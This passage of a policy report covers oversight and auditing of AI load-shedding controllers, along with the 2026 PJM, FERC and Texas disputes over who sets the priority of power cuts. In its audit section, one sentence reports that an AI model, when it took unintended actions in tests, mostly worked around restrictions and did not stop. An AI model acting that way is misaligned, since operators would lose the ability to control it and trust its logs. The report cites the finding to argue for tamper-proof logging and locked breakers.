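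The utility must also decide what happens if nobody answers. If an unapproved plan lapses after two minutes, one distracted operator could let the frequency fall. If it goes ahead, the operator has only a veto, which is weaker control than approval. A sensible compromise might be to let unanswered plans lapse until the generators' nine-minute timer starts, and carry them out by default after that.

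### Approval in seconds

When only seconds are available, a person can't approve each cut before the relay acts. NERC issued an alert in 2026 about events on this timescale. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports that very large computing customers had suddenly reduced their demand and that NERC had also observed significant oscillations on the grid, all within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, which had until August 3 to respond. A sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much power, so load shedding would make the problem worse. But a shortage can develop just as fast when a large power station fails.

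People can only approve such actions in advance, as they do with relays. An engineer can test a relay by feeding it a falling frequency and seeing when it opens. A trained policy is much harder to approve this way, because it may respond to hundreds of measurements in combinations that nobody has tried. The utility could limit it to a list of feeders and a maximum number of megawatts, and require it to return control to staff after the first cut. With those limits it would be not far from a relay, and the utility would have to ask what the learning adds. (It might cut less load to do the same job, as some controllers have in simulation.)

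A stop button doesn't change this much. It can prevent a second wrong cut, but the first will already have happened.

The February 2021 emergency is only weak evidence for removing human approval. Frequency took nine minutes to fall to its lowest point, long enough for a person to start a prepared rotation but not to check every feeder in it. An operator most needed a long list of eligible feeders that somebody had already checked.

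### Before the emergency: a dated list

For a load-shedding controller to be auditable, the utility has to fix and date its priority list before an emergency. The record should also include the controller's objective function and hard constraints, the length of each outage turn, the fallback list for when permitted feeders run out, and the versions of all models and software. Otherwise, the utility could change the list afterwards and nobody could prove it.

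To keep the list from attackers, the utility can give the file to its regulator in confidence and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one feeder produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly recover the list from the string alone. After the event, the regulator can confirm that the list is the original by recalculating the hash and checking that it matches the published one.

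Operators will sometimes need to change the priority list during an emergency, for example when a substation floods or a church becomes a shelter. Auditors can accept these changes as long as each one is recorded with a time, a name and a reason.

### During the emergency: the log

The second step is to record what the controller received and what it did.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
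|---|---|
| Time and size of each order | How much the utility had to cut |
| Forecast and measured load on each feeder | Which other plans were possible |
| Text that a language model read, with its instructions and the results from its tools | Whether it saw the relevant facts |
| The proposed plan, the approved plan, and who approved it and when | Which choices were the controller's and which were a person's |
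| Each breaker's openings and closings, with the cause | Which outages were load shedding and which were storm damage |

Researchers who studied the Texas outages lacked the last of these.

The log should include a language model's own explanation, but only as one more output to check. The controller should not be able to edit the log or reach a protected breaker by another route. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that when its model Claude took unintended actions in tests and internal use, it mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Smart meters provide a useful second record because they track when each home lost power, independently of the controller's log.

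### Afterwards: replay and comparison

In the third step, the auditor loads the dated list, the saved software and the logged inputs into a simulator and reruns the emergency. CSIS recommends using digital twins, which are detailed simulated copies of a real grid, to test AI before a utility deploys it. The same copy would also work for the replay.

The auditor first runs the replay with nothing changed, to check that it works. A numerical optimiser, or a trained policy with its randomness switched off, should produce the same plan again. If the log contains 400 switching actions and the replay reproduces 396, the auditor needs to explain the other four before trusting any other result. A language-model agent may give a different plan each time, so the auditor has to run it perhaps a hundred times and report the range. If the clinic loses power in 40 of 100 runs, the auditor can report that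 chance was partly responsible for what happened that night.

Then the auditor changes one thing at a time, such as the protected list or the demand forecast. A feeder that was off for three hours drew no power, so for these runs the auditor has to estimate its demand in those hours and the surge when it reconnects. The auditor should try high and low estimates to see whether the conclusion holds.

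The last step compares the controller's schedule with other feasible schedules. A feasible schedule sheds the ordered amount at every moment, leaves enough load under relay protection and respects the limits of the switches. It also uses only what was known at the time. A schedule that spares a neighbourhood because the auditor now knows the shortage ended at noon isn't a fair comparison.

An auditor could generate a thousand feasible schedules at random and count how many treat two districts more unequally than the controller's schedule did. If only ten do, the controller's choice needs explaining. If half do, the inequality probably comes from the rules and the network that all the schedules share.

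### An invented example

Suppose a utility sheds 80 MW for ten hours. Its customers live in two equally large groups of neighbourhoods, North and South, which draw 100 MW each. Afterwards the log shows that homes in North were without power for five hours on average and homes in South for three. Residents of North blame the new AI controller.

The dated list shows no protected feeders in North. In South, which has a hospital and a water plant, it shows 40 of the 100 MW on feeders that the controller may not open. That leaves 160 MW to rotate across both areas. Shedding 80 MW means turning each eligible feeder off half the time, or five hours. North averages five hours without power. South averages three, because 60 percent of its customers lose power for five hours and the rest don't lose it at all.

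The auditor then replays the night with no protected feeders. Equal turns would give everyone four hours, since 80 MW is two-fifths of 200. The controller gives North 4.1 hours and South 3.9. The gap falls from 2 hours to 0.2, so the protected list accounted for 1.8 hours of it, or 90 percent. The remaining 0.2 may come from how the controller ranks feeders, or from feeders of different sizes that don't divide evenly into turns.

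A second replay keeps the list but replaces the controller with strictly equal turns. This gives five hours and three again, which suggests that the controller added nothing to the gap. The two replays disagree slightly because the list and the controller affect each other. With 40 MW off limits, the controller was less able to favour either side. An auditor should report both figures, since choosing one would make the controller look a little better or worse than the evidence supports.

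| Replay | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 5.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| No protected feeders | 4.1 hours | 3.9 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Same list, strictly equal turns | 5.0 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Only the hospital and water plant protected, strictly equal turns | 4.2 hours | 3.8 hours | 0.4 hours |

The last row is more practical than the second, which would mean cutting off the hospital. If the hospital and the water plant draw only 10 MW, and the other 30 MW on their feeders goes to ordinary neighbours, switches further down the line could separate them. That would make 190 MW available to rotate, and each eligible feeder would be off for about 4.2 hours. Most of the gap would disappear with both critical sites still connected, so North's residents would do better to ask for those switches than for a different controller.

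The Public Utility Commission of Texas can already examine whether a utility followed its load-shedding plan. In this example the utility followed its plan exactly, so this check alone would not reveal a problem.

If the replay without protected feeders had instead given 4.9 and 3.1 hours, the list would explain almost none of the gap, and the auditor would look for the cause in the controller. North might have larger feeders, and the objective function might include a small penalty for every switch operation. The controller would then keep choosing North, because it could reach 80 MW with fewer switch operations. The engineer who added the penalty to reduce wear on the breakers might never have considered its effect on neighbourhoods.

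## The disputes of 2026 over who may change the order

An auditor who checks a controller's switching against the priority list has to know which list was in force at the time. In 2026 that became harder to determine in the area run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. The US energy secretary repeatedly gave PJM temporary power to move data centres onto their own generators before any household lost supply. PJM then proposed a lasting rule that would have put many new data centres even earlier in the sequence, and FERC rejected most of it. Texas dealt with the same problem through a state law and a rule about who may give orders to ERCOT.

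These disputes are about large loads, very large single customers that are typically data centres. PJM forecasts that demand in its area will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities.

### The Energy Department's emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity the secretary thinks will best meet an emergency. On January 22, 2026, Secretary Chris Wright wrote a letter about using backup generators during grid emergencies. PJM applied for an order within days and asked for several more during the year.

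| Order | In force until | What prompted it or what it added |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | January 31, then extended to February 2 | First of the year's backup-generator orders to PJM |
| May 18 | May 20 | Unusually hot weather while plants were down for maintenance |
| Late June | Extended on July 3 to July 7 | Forecast peaks of about 160,000 MW or more on July 1 and 2 |
| July 14 | July 21 | Also told PJM to run specified generating units |

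All four orders let PJM direct backup generators to run "as a last resort" before or during a level 3 alert, the load-shedding stage. When a data centre drawing 100 MW switches to its own generators, it frees as much power for everyone else as disconnecting it would, but its computers keep working. The Department of Energy's May order, *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), puts the available backup capacity across the country at "tens of gigawatts". PJM said it wanted to avoid cutting off homes.

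PJM told the department that it would try its other tools first, except for lowering voltages and using services that respond to frequency. The orders therefore added a new step to the sequence, after customers who are paid to reduce their demand have been called on and before feeders are disconnected. PJM could call on its transmission owners and distribution utilities to carry it out.

Conditions during the evening peak on July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the generators, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the June order. It is unclear whether PJM used this power at any other time. If it did, a record should exist, because the May and July orders required PJM to notify the department within a day and list the generators involved.

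The secretary issued the orders quickly. PJM applied for the May order on May 17, when it expected to have less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak, and the secretary signed it on May 18. The secretary granted the July extension on the day PJM asked for it, and set it to end on July 7, one day later than PJM had requested. Review is slower. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), its page on the January orders, lists an order granting a request for rehearing on February 4, two days after the extended order had expired.

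The exact wording would matter a good deal for a controller. The May order covers backup generators at data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites. The corresponding paragraph of the July extension refers only to backup generators, although the rest of the document makes clear that the department had large sites in mind. Both exempt generators that serve a critical need, such as those at hospitals, 911 call centres, water plants, gas pipelines "or other similar facilities", so someone has to decide whether a dialysis centre, for example, is similar enough.

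The May order expired at 11:59 p.m. Eastern Standard Time, but the eastern states were on daylight time, so by a literal reading it lasted until 12:59 a.m. local time. A person would probably not notice or care, but software that compares timestamps would have to use one of the two times.

The orders also don't rank customers. They direct generators to run but don't mention disconnecting a data centre that refuses or whose generators fail to start. The word "delivery" in the statute might support an order about which customers to supply, but none of these orders used it that way.

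A different federal body, FERC, handles payment for compliance. Under the May and July orders, the companies involved must file any necessary rate changes with FERC. The process can take a while. On October 19, FERC rejected, for at least the second time, a power company's proposal for recovering the cost of obeying a different 202(c) order, for a generating unit at Centralia. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's digest of the commission's decisions, the company may try again.

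### PJM's plan to reduce new large loads first

PJM expects its shortage to last for years, while an emergency order lasts only days. In August it asked FERC to approve an Interim Resource Adequacy Service, which consisted mainly of reducing demand from new large loads when supply ran short.

The filing, PJM (2026), covered large loads that go into service after June 1, 2027, and growth after that date at sites previously too small to count as large loads. After three consecutive years that met certain conditions in the tariff, the cutoff date would have moved later, and only sites connected after the new date would have counted as new. PJM left out areas where utilities arrange their own generating capacity outside its auctions.

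A new data centre could avoid the scheme if it brought enough new generating capacity to meet its needs, or if it was covered by the Reliability Backstop Procurement, a special purchase of capacity that PJM was planning at the time. PJM linked these conditions to a White House pledge in which technology companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need.

PJM would have called for reductions only when it judged that supply might be too low to maintain reserves or keep the network within limits that prevent cascading failures. New large loads without their own capacity would then have had to cut their demand before the customers paid to do so at level 1 of an alert. This would have moved such a data centre from nearly last in the order, its place under the emergency orders, to first.

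| Position in the sequence | Who reduces demand | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New large loads without new capacity | PJM's proposal, rejected in October |
| 2 | Customers paid to reduce their demand | PJM's existing rules |
| 3 | Large sites with backup generators | A 202(c) order, while one is in force |
| 4 | Other customers, by load shedding | PJM's instruction and the utilities' plans |

PJM's proposal would have assigned each distribution utility's area a number of megawatts to cut, in proportion to the area's share of new large load that had no new generation to supply it. PJM did not propose to switch off any data centre itself.

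Suppose PJM needs 600 MW from three utilities. Utility A has a peak demand of 20,000 MW, including 1,500 MW of new data centres that brought no capacity. Utility B has a peak of 10,000 MW, including 500 MW of such data centres. Utility C also has a peak of 10,000 MW but no new data centres.

| Utility | Share by peak demand, as in Texas | Share under PJM's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 MW | 450 MW |
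| B | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| C | 150 MW | 0 MW |

Under PJM's formula, growth in utility A's area doesn't increase the cuts to utility C's customers. It is less certain that utility A's own households would benefit. PJM left the plans for reducing retail customers' demand to the states, "encouraging (but not mandating)" them, in the filing's words, to revise those plans. If utility A's state had done so, the utility could have met its share by reducing the new data centres' demand by 30 percent. If not, the utility would still have had to cut 450 MW, and under its existing plan it might have done so on ordinary feeders.

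To help states with this, PJM proposed a Large Load Registry that would record new and existing large loads. States and utilities could use it to identify the sites that were supposed to be cut first. A site that reduced its demand could receive compensation or waive it, and the states and their utilities would decide how to share the cost.

PJM had some reason to expect the states' support. In November 2025, their organisation, OPSI (2025), had described a similar arrangement in which utilities would curtail "non-firm" large loads before other customers and before using paid demand reductions. OPSI added that curtailment would have to follow the law of the state where the load was located, and that it preferred contracts between large loads and new power plants.

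### Why FERC rejected most of it

FERC ruled on October 9, 57 days after the filing. It accepted PJM's definition of a large load and the registry, but rejected the interim service and the rules on bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected them because they either appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or PJM had not shown them to be reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote a separate statement. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) likewise reports that FERC objected that the curtailment plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory.

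The jurisdictional objection comes from how the Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity. FERC regulates wholesale sales and transmission between states, while the states regulate retail sales and local distribution. A data centre that buys from its local utility is a retail customer, even if it uses as much power as a city.

PJM argued that its plan respected this boundary because it would only send megawatt instructions to utilities, as grid operators already do when they order load shedding. The states would decide which customers had to respond. PJM called this "cooperative federalism" and cited earlier FERC decisions in support.

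This argument is reasonable but has a weakness. An ordinary load-shedding order does not specify which customers lose power. PJM would have issued its instruction only because of one class of retail customers, sized it according to their demand, and exempted only those who met the conditions in its tariff. That looks a lot like setting terms for retail service. If PJM had replied that states were free to cut other customers instead, it would have weakened its claim that the plan protected households.

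FERC does have authority over some reductions in retail customers' demand. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that it may regulate what grid operators pay customers who offer to use less. On October 23, two weeks after the PJM decision, FERC conditionally accepted new penalties for resources that fail to meet their obligations to the Midwestern grid operator MISO in emergencies. Those resources, including customers who agreed to reduce demand, had signed up voluntarily, whereas PJM's new large loads would have had to be cut first unless they brought capacity.

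The second objection is about fairness between customers. The Act allows a tariff to treat customers differently, but the company proposing it must show that the difference is justified. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because their growth was causing the shortage. The scheme would also have applied only in years when these loads left the region short of capacity, and they could have avoided it.

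The date is harder to defend. If two identical 200 MW data centres had opened in May and July 2027, they would have put the same strain on the grid in an emergency that winter, but PJM's plan would have reduced power only to the second. PJM could answer that the second one's owners knew the terms when they connected. Priority would then be part of a bargain, much as it was in the old interruptible gas contracts, rather than a judgement about whose electricity matters more.

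FERC's decision leaves open whether utilities may cut data centres first. PJM had failed to justify this particular plan, and part of it appeared to fall under state authority. The rejection left the issue "largely in the hands of states", according to an excerpt in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). States could now adopt different rules, so during a single PJM emergency, a utility in Virginia might cut power to its data centres first while one in Ohio rotated outages among homes.

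An earlier FERC decision had already narrowed the options. PJM's independent market monitor, which looks for problems in PJM's markets, had asked FERC to establish that PJM could turn large loads away. FERC denied the complaint on March 23, RTO Insider reported. It found that PJM has to work out how much capacity the region needs and identify any shortfall, but doesn't have to solve one. FERC stressed that the complaint's procedural failings were unrelated to how serious the problem was.

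By mid-October, PJM could keep a list of the large loads but had no approved federal tariff for reducing the new ones first. The energy secretary's powers were unaffected because they come from a different section of the Act, so in another heatwave PJM could still apply for a few days' authority over the backup generators at many of the same sites.

### The November filings

Meanwhile, FERC was pressing grid operators to change how large loads connect. The pressure came partly from the energy secretary, who can propose rules for FERC to consider and had done so for large loads in October 2025. In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM to defend or revise its rules. The order refers to a "host of urgent challenges" in serving these customers reliably and affordably (FERC, 2026).

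PJM and other grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and new generators together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and clearer costs. A faster review could reduce future shortages by matching data centres with power stations earlier, but it doesn't determine whose power a control room should cut during a shortage.

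The backstop purchase of capacity is also unfinished. On September 29, FERC accepted PJM's proposal but suspended it for five months. FERC asked for written arguments on who should pay, how transmission owners can leave and how much financial security buyers must provide. It encouraged PJM to file a revised version instead of going through that process.

In a third proceeding, NERC asked FERC on October 21 to approve two new categories of registered company, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator. NERC's reliability standards apply to registered companies, so registration could allow federal bodies to place duties directly on data centres, which now receive most instructions through a utility. NERC proposed the categories because of the sites' electrical behaviour, including the sudden drops in demand that led to its alert in May. Standards written to address that behaviour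 need not cover priority in a shortage, though they might give grid operators better control of the sites.

### Texas: a state law for large loads

Texas has less trouble with the boundary between federal and state authority because nearly all of ERCOT's electricity trade stays within the state. FERC therefore doesn't regulate its market rates, and the legislature can make rules for the grid operator, the utilities and their customers in one law. Federal emergency powers still apply. During the February 2021 storm, the Energy Department issued a 202(c) order that let Texas power stations exceed their pollution limits.

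Senate Bill 6, which the legislature passed in 2025, applies mainly to customers with a demand of at least 75 MW. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have arrangements and equipment that let their utility curtail them during load shedding. In an emergency, the law also lets ERCOT, after giving notice, have utilities tell large customers with backup generators to run them or reduce demand. PJM had to ask the energy secretary for comparable authority each time. Large customers can also offer to reduce their demand in exchange for payment before an emergency begins.

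This changes the utilities' habit of leaving big industrial sites connected. But a law that makes it possible to cut off a data centre doesn't necessarily mean it will be cut off first. That depends on how severe the shortage is.

The invented utility in the account of February 2021 had 5,500 MW of load that it could rotate. If 500 MW of data centres connect, their demand adds 500 MW to the utility's share of any shortage. The table shows how many minutes per hour the feeders already in the rotation would go without power.

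| Treatment of the data centres | Cut of 1,000 MW before they connected | Cut of 5,000 MW before they connected |
|---|---|---|
| Never cut | 16 | 60 (no rotation) |
| Take equal turns with the feeders | 15 | 55 |
| Cut first | 11 | 55 |

In the mild shortage, cutting the data centres first gives the other customers the same 11 minutes an hour as if the data centres had never arrived, while equal turns barely help them. In the severe shortage, the data centres are off nearly all the time either way, and the utility's ability to cut them at all matters most. Most emergencies are milder than the one in 2021, so where data centres fall in the order is likely to matter more often than that event suggests.

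Senate Bill 6 also covers data centres built beside existing power stations. These sites may take electricity that previously went to the public grid. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* implements this part of the law by setting criteria for ERCOT's study of each arrangement. This lets regulators address some conflicts without time pressure, while a project is still being planned.

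### Spoken orders to ERCOT

The Texas commission can also intervene during an emergency. Section 25.368 of the Texas Administrative Code, a 2026 rule, sets out how the commission may direct ERCOT. Directives normally have to follow a formal process, but in an emergency the commission may give them orally.

While the commission was writing the rule, the city of Houston asked it to include examples of such directives, like an order to favour hospitals. The commission declined. Houston's request was sensible, because a utility can prepare for an instruction much better if it has some idea what to expect. There is also a case for refusing, because people might treat a list of examples as a limit, and the commission would not want to argue, while the frequency was falling, about whether an unforeseen problem resembled one of them.

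The commission has made consequential decisions under pressure before. On February 15, 2021, with millions of people losing power, it ordered ERCOT to make sure that wholesale prices reflected the shortage, which meant the maximum of $9,000 per MWh. ERCOT had to act at once, but companies challenged the orders the commission issued that week, and the Texas Supreme Court didn't uphold them until June 2024, more than three years later. An order about hospitals would raise a further difficulty that these pricing orders didn't, because ERCOT doesn't choose which feeders lose power.

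Suppose a commissioner tells ERCOT by telephone to favour hospitals, and ERCOT passes this on. The instruction may change nothing for most utilities, which already keep hospital feeders out of the rotation. But one utility has run out of eligible feeders, and its fallback plan is to add to the rotation those hospitals whose generators have recently passed a test. Its staff have to decide whether "favour" forbids that, whether the instruction covers a dialysis centre, and whether an instruction addressed to ERCOT overrides the discretion that section 25.52 gives the utility. An experienced operator would ring back and ask, but a controller would first need somebody to turn the instruction into a list of breakers.

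### What a controller would have to obey

In PJM, the authority to change the order of cuts is now split among the energy secretary, FERC, the grid operator, the states and the utilities. In Texas, the utility commission can add an instruction during an emergency. Each may be acting within its powers, but nobody has made sure that their instructions are compatible, so a controller could receive two lawful instructions that it can't carry out at the same time.

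Suppose a 202(c) order is in force on a hot evening in PJM, and a distribution utility's AI controller has authority to shed up to 200 MW from an approved list. The state's plan puts a 60 MW data centre near the end of that list because the centre has a contract for firm supply.

1. At 6:40 p.m., PJM uses the order to have the data centre run its backup generators. The controller expects 60 MW of relief.
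2. At 6:50, only half the generators have started, and the data centre is still drawing 30 MW from the grid.
3. At 6:55, PJM declares level 3 and tells the utility to shed 90 MW.

The controller could open the data centre's breaker and take the remaining 60 MW from homes. That seems close to the federal order's purpose of sparing households. But the order required the site to run generators and did not authorise the utility to disconnect it, and the state's plan requires cutting other feeders first. If the controller follows the plan, it takes all 90 MW from homes while a data centre that should have left the grid keeps drawing power. A lawyer could defend either choice, but would probably need more than five minutes to do so.

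Giving the controller a rule that federal instructions always win would also not be enough, because the federal order in this example doesn't resolve the question. A rule that the latest instruction wins would be worse, because a routine megawatt order could then override a protection for hospitals issued an hour earlier.

The controller therefore needs the legal authority behind each instruction, the customers it covers and when it expires, as well as its text. The utility would have to record these details for every change to the list, along with the time, name and reason that an auditor needs. It could then settle foreseeable conflicts in advance, such as what to do if a backup generator fails. For spoken directives, it would also have to confirm that the caller was from the commission or the grid operator, since otherwise someone could easily switch off part of a city with a convincing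 telephone call.

Some conflicts will still be new, and for these the utility can have the controller carry out the undisputed part while a person decides the rest. In the example, 60 MW has to come from ordinary feeders whichever instruction prevails, so the controller can cut those feeders immediately. The person then decides only whether the last 30 MW comes from the data centre or from ten more 3 MW feeders.

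## Arguments over who should hold the decision

Setting load-shedding priorities involves four decisions, and choosing where to cut the last 30 MW is only one of them. In the case of a dialysis clinic, a legislature may set the principle that outages should not endanger patients. An engineer turns that principle into a list and code by finding the clinic's feeder and either locking its breaker or giving the feeder a weight. During an emergency, an operator who hears that the clinic has closed may want to depart from the list and cut its feeder. Months later, someone has to judge whether that decision was right.

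These decisions call for different qualities. Whoever chooses the principle can take their time but needs some claim to speak for the people who will lose power. Writing the list takes knowledge of the network, and departing from it takes speed. Whoever judges the result should not be judging their own work. Texas utilities write the lists and can depart from them. They also choose much of the principle, because the state's rules don't rank critical loads.

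### Six candidates

The table rates six possible decision-makers, though the details of an arrangement could change many of these ratings.

| Candidate | Local knowledge | Speed | Public legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature or regulator | Low | Days to years | High | Lobbying, elections | Voters, courts |
| Grid operator | Low below the level of the utility | Minutes | Moderate | Small | State regulator |
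| Distribution utility | High | Minutes | Low | Costs, large customers | Regulator, possibly courts |
| Customers, by contract | High about their own needs | Fixed in advance | Limited to those who sign | Each buys its own advantage | The other party to the contract |
| Affected communities | High about their own streets | Weeks or months | High if representative | Each favours its own area | Often nobody |
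| Supplier of the controller | Low | Fixed in advance | None | Sales, avoiding blame | The utility that buys it |

Legislators and regulators have the best claim to choose the principle, since whose safety counts most is a political question. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Skibell after the 2021 storm that there were no explicit equity or public safety standards for rolling blackouts. Slocum thought it "entirely possible and appropriate" to write standards that protect vulnerable communities.

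Gersen and Stephenson argue in *Over-Accountability* that making officials answer to the public can lead to worse decisions, because even fully rational citizens may reward a bad action if they are poorly informed. Voters would notice a dark street but not the gas compressor that kept a power station running, so an official facing an election might protect the street. This is a good reason to keep politicians from choosing which feeders to cut, but a weaker reason to keep them from setting a general principle, which they can debate in public before anyone knows where the next shortage will fall. Bressman argues in *Beyond Accountability* that political control isn't enough to make an agency legitimate, because the agency must also avoid acting arbitrarily. On that view, a regulator that ranked clinics above compressors would have to explain its reasons to the public even if the governor approved.

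The grid operator's main advantage is independence. Chief Justice Nathan Hecht, in *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* (2023), noted that state law requires ERCOT, the Texas operator, to be "sufficiently independent" of any company that produces or sells electricity. The governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House appoint the committee that selects eight of ERCOT's board members. ERCOT can't see individual feeders, so it couldn't write a detailed list unless utilities sent it far more data. But it can see across company boundaries. If a compressor in one utility's area supplies a power station that serves another's, the first utility has little reason to give the compressor enough weight, and ERCOT could correct its priority.

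Texas leaves the choice to distribution utilities because they know which feeder supplies which street. Oncor told Skibell that it had allocated the 2021 blackouts by critical infrastructure and engineering considerations alone. The company meant this as a defence, but some critics saw it as part of the problem. Utilities also have to pay for the switches that would make rotation fairer, and a refinery can complain more effectively than a street of tenants. The utilities' best reply is that a regulator can check their work. Texas companies file emergency operations plans with the commission (ERCOT, *Notice of PUCT Electric Service Emergency Operations Plan (EOP) filings*, 2026), and the commission could ask for a controller's weights and constraints in the same filing.

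The case for contracts rests on Chao and Wilson's point that customers know their own losses best. The main objection, apart from the bias towards richer customers, is that when one customer buys priority, the cut moves to someone without a contract. Limiting contracts to large customers who volunteer and have their own breakers partly addresses this, provided the price reflects the extra outages for everyone else. Most Texas households would also struggle to find the right company to contract with. In the competitive parts of the state, they buy electricity from a retailer, which has no say in which feeders are cut off. *Texas Courts Cold as Ice to Winter Storm Uri Victims* (Curriden, 2026) reports that energy companies fighting lawsuits over the storm argue that deregulation left them with no contractual relationship with the public.

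Residents know things that may be missing from a utility's database, such as which church will open as a shelter and who on the street uses an oxygen machine. Health care offers some evidence for involving them. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examines a programme for managing waiting times that consulted many groups but left the public out of its decisions, so nobody could know whether the experts had identified the reasons the public would have thought relevant. The advocates Skibell interviewed asked for less than control, mainly openness about how utilities choose and better protection for vulnerable people. If communities had a vote, well-organised neighbourhoods could push outages onto others. A utility could reduce this risk by choosing a panel of residents by lot, from both protected and unprotected feeders, and asking the panel about principles rather than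 particular circuits.

The supplier of an AI controller can end up choosing by default whom to cut off, though few people would openly argue that it should. If its product arrives with critical loads weighted at ten, and thirty utilities never change that number, one company has set the priority of hospitals in thirty places. The supplier's engineers know how the objective function behaves and can warn a utility when a weight won't have the effect it expects. But utilities could insist that suppliers leave the weights blank, so that a named member of the utility's staff has to fill them in. The supplier would then only have to show that the code follows the utility's priorities.

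Most of these arguments are about people making decisions for other people and have to be adapted to apply to software. CSIS argues specifically about AI on the grid that human oversight of critical decisions can ensure accountability. This supports having a person in charge but doesn't favour any of the bodies that might employ that person.

### A fair process when principles conflict

Health services have long had to ration care without agreeing on a principle for doing it. In a 1997 article about health insurers, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a rationing procedure called accountability for reasonableness. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, its premise is that people agree more easily on a fair process than on principles of fairness. The process must meet four conditions, which *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out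 in full. The right-hand column applies them to a priority list.

| Condition | What it requires | For load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant | Danger to patients and fuel for power stations count, but the size of a customer's bill doesn't |
| Publicity | Public access to decisions and the reasons for them | The utility publishes its tiers, its weights and why it chose them |
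| Revision and appeals | A way to challenge decisions and have them revised | A clinic can contest its tier before winter |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or public regulation to ensure the other three | The regulator can reject a list that skipped a step |

Texas meets these conditions best for gas facilities, because its tiers are public and it has a procedure for changing a facility's status. It has no comparable procedure for a neighbourhood whose feeder is always eligible for cuts.

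There is no time to hear an appeal while the frequency is falling. Intensive care has a similar problem, and *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* uses the framework to analyse recommendations for rationing intensive care. Hospitals can debate their criteria in advance and review cases later, and utilities could do the same. The parallel is imperfect because a doctor can examine each patient, while a control room can measure only the load on a feeder.

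Daniels and Sabin were writing about human institutions, where a committee can state its reasons. An optimiser's weights can serve as a kind of stated reason, because a resident can read that a clinic counts ten times as much as a shop and object. A trained policy with no explicit list provides nothing comparable, and its owner could publish millions of network parameters without explaining why it tends to cut one district first. A utility that took the relevance and publicity conditions seriously would therefore have to keep the ranking outside the trained part of the controller.

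A fair procedure can also produce a terrible result. *Evaluating healthcare priority setting at the meso level* reviewed 16 evaluations of how health services set priorities. Eleven assessed only the procedure, two only the consequences, and three both. Utilities have less excuse for ignoring consequences, since they can record how many hours each feeder was off. If a priority list passed every procedural test but left one district dark for three days, the regulator should still want to change it.

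### Publishing the list without helping an attacker

The study that sets out the four conditions states the publicity condition strongly: "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned." Applied literally, this would require publishing every protected feeder and the reason for its protection. An attacker could then identify the compressors that supply the largest power stations.

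Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In 2021, outsiders had no way to notice that gas facilities were missing from the utilities' lists. But the utilities could have caught many of those omissions by privately telling each facility whether it was listed. Similarly, a clinic that wants to appeal its tier needs to know the tier and the reasons for it, but not the location of every compressor.

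Residents usually complain about how their area compares with others, so a utility could publish the share of feeders it may cut in each district, along with the definition of each tier. It should combine small districts before publishing, because if a district has two feeders and its only important building is a pumping station, the figures reveal a good deal about that station. They reveal very little about any one site in a district with 40 feeders, 15 of them protected.

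California already goes further by printing each customer's outage block on the bill. A patient attacker could collect bills and map the exempt circuits, but the block number doesn't reveal whether a circuit is exempt because of a hospital, a prison or a military base. In a long blackout, anyone with a view of the city can see which streets still have power, so keeping the protected areas secret is less useful than it may seem. The reasons for protection and information about individual homes are more sensitive. CSIS recommends anonymising customer data because it can show when people are at home, and a register of ventilators would reveal much more.

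### Who answers in court today

Curriden reported in February 2026 that about 31,600 Texas residents and business owners had sued more than 220 energy companies over the 2021 storm. The courts had spent five years deciding who could be sued, no case had reached trial, and no witness had given a deposition.

| Defendant | Result |
|---|---|
| ERCOT | Immune from suit, except for constitutional claims (June 2023) |
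| Gas producers and electricity retailers | Trial judge dismissed the claims |
| Power generators | Texas Supreme Court ended the appeals, leaving the dismissal in place (March 2026) |
| Distribution utilities | Nuisance claims dismissed for good, gross negligence claims may continue if residents plead them better (June 2025) |

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the court gave no reasons for ending the generators' cases, so that decision is little help in working out who should be held responsible for an outage. The other two Supreme Court rulings are more informative.

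In the ERCOT case, all nine justices agreed that ERCOT is a "governmental unit" under the Texas Tort Claims Act, which allowed it to appeal before trial, and that the Public Utility Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over the issues behind the claims. The court also held, five to four, that ERCOT has sovereign immunity as an arm of the state, though the immunity covers only its role as grid operator and doesn't bar constitutional claims. CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, sued over electricity prices during the storm, and the investors behind Panda Power said that misleading forecasts had led them to build power plants, so neither lawsuit was about feeders.

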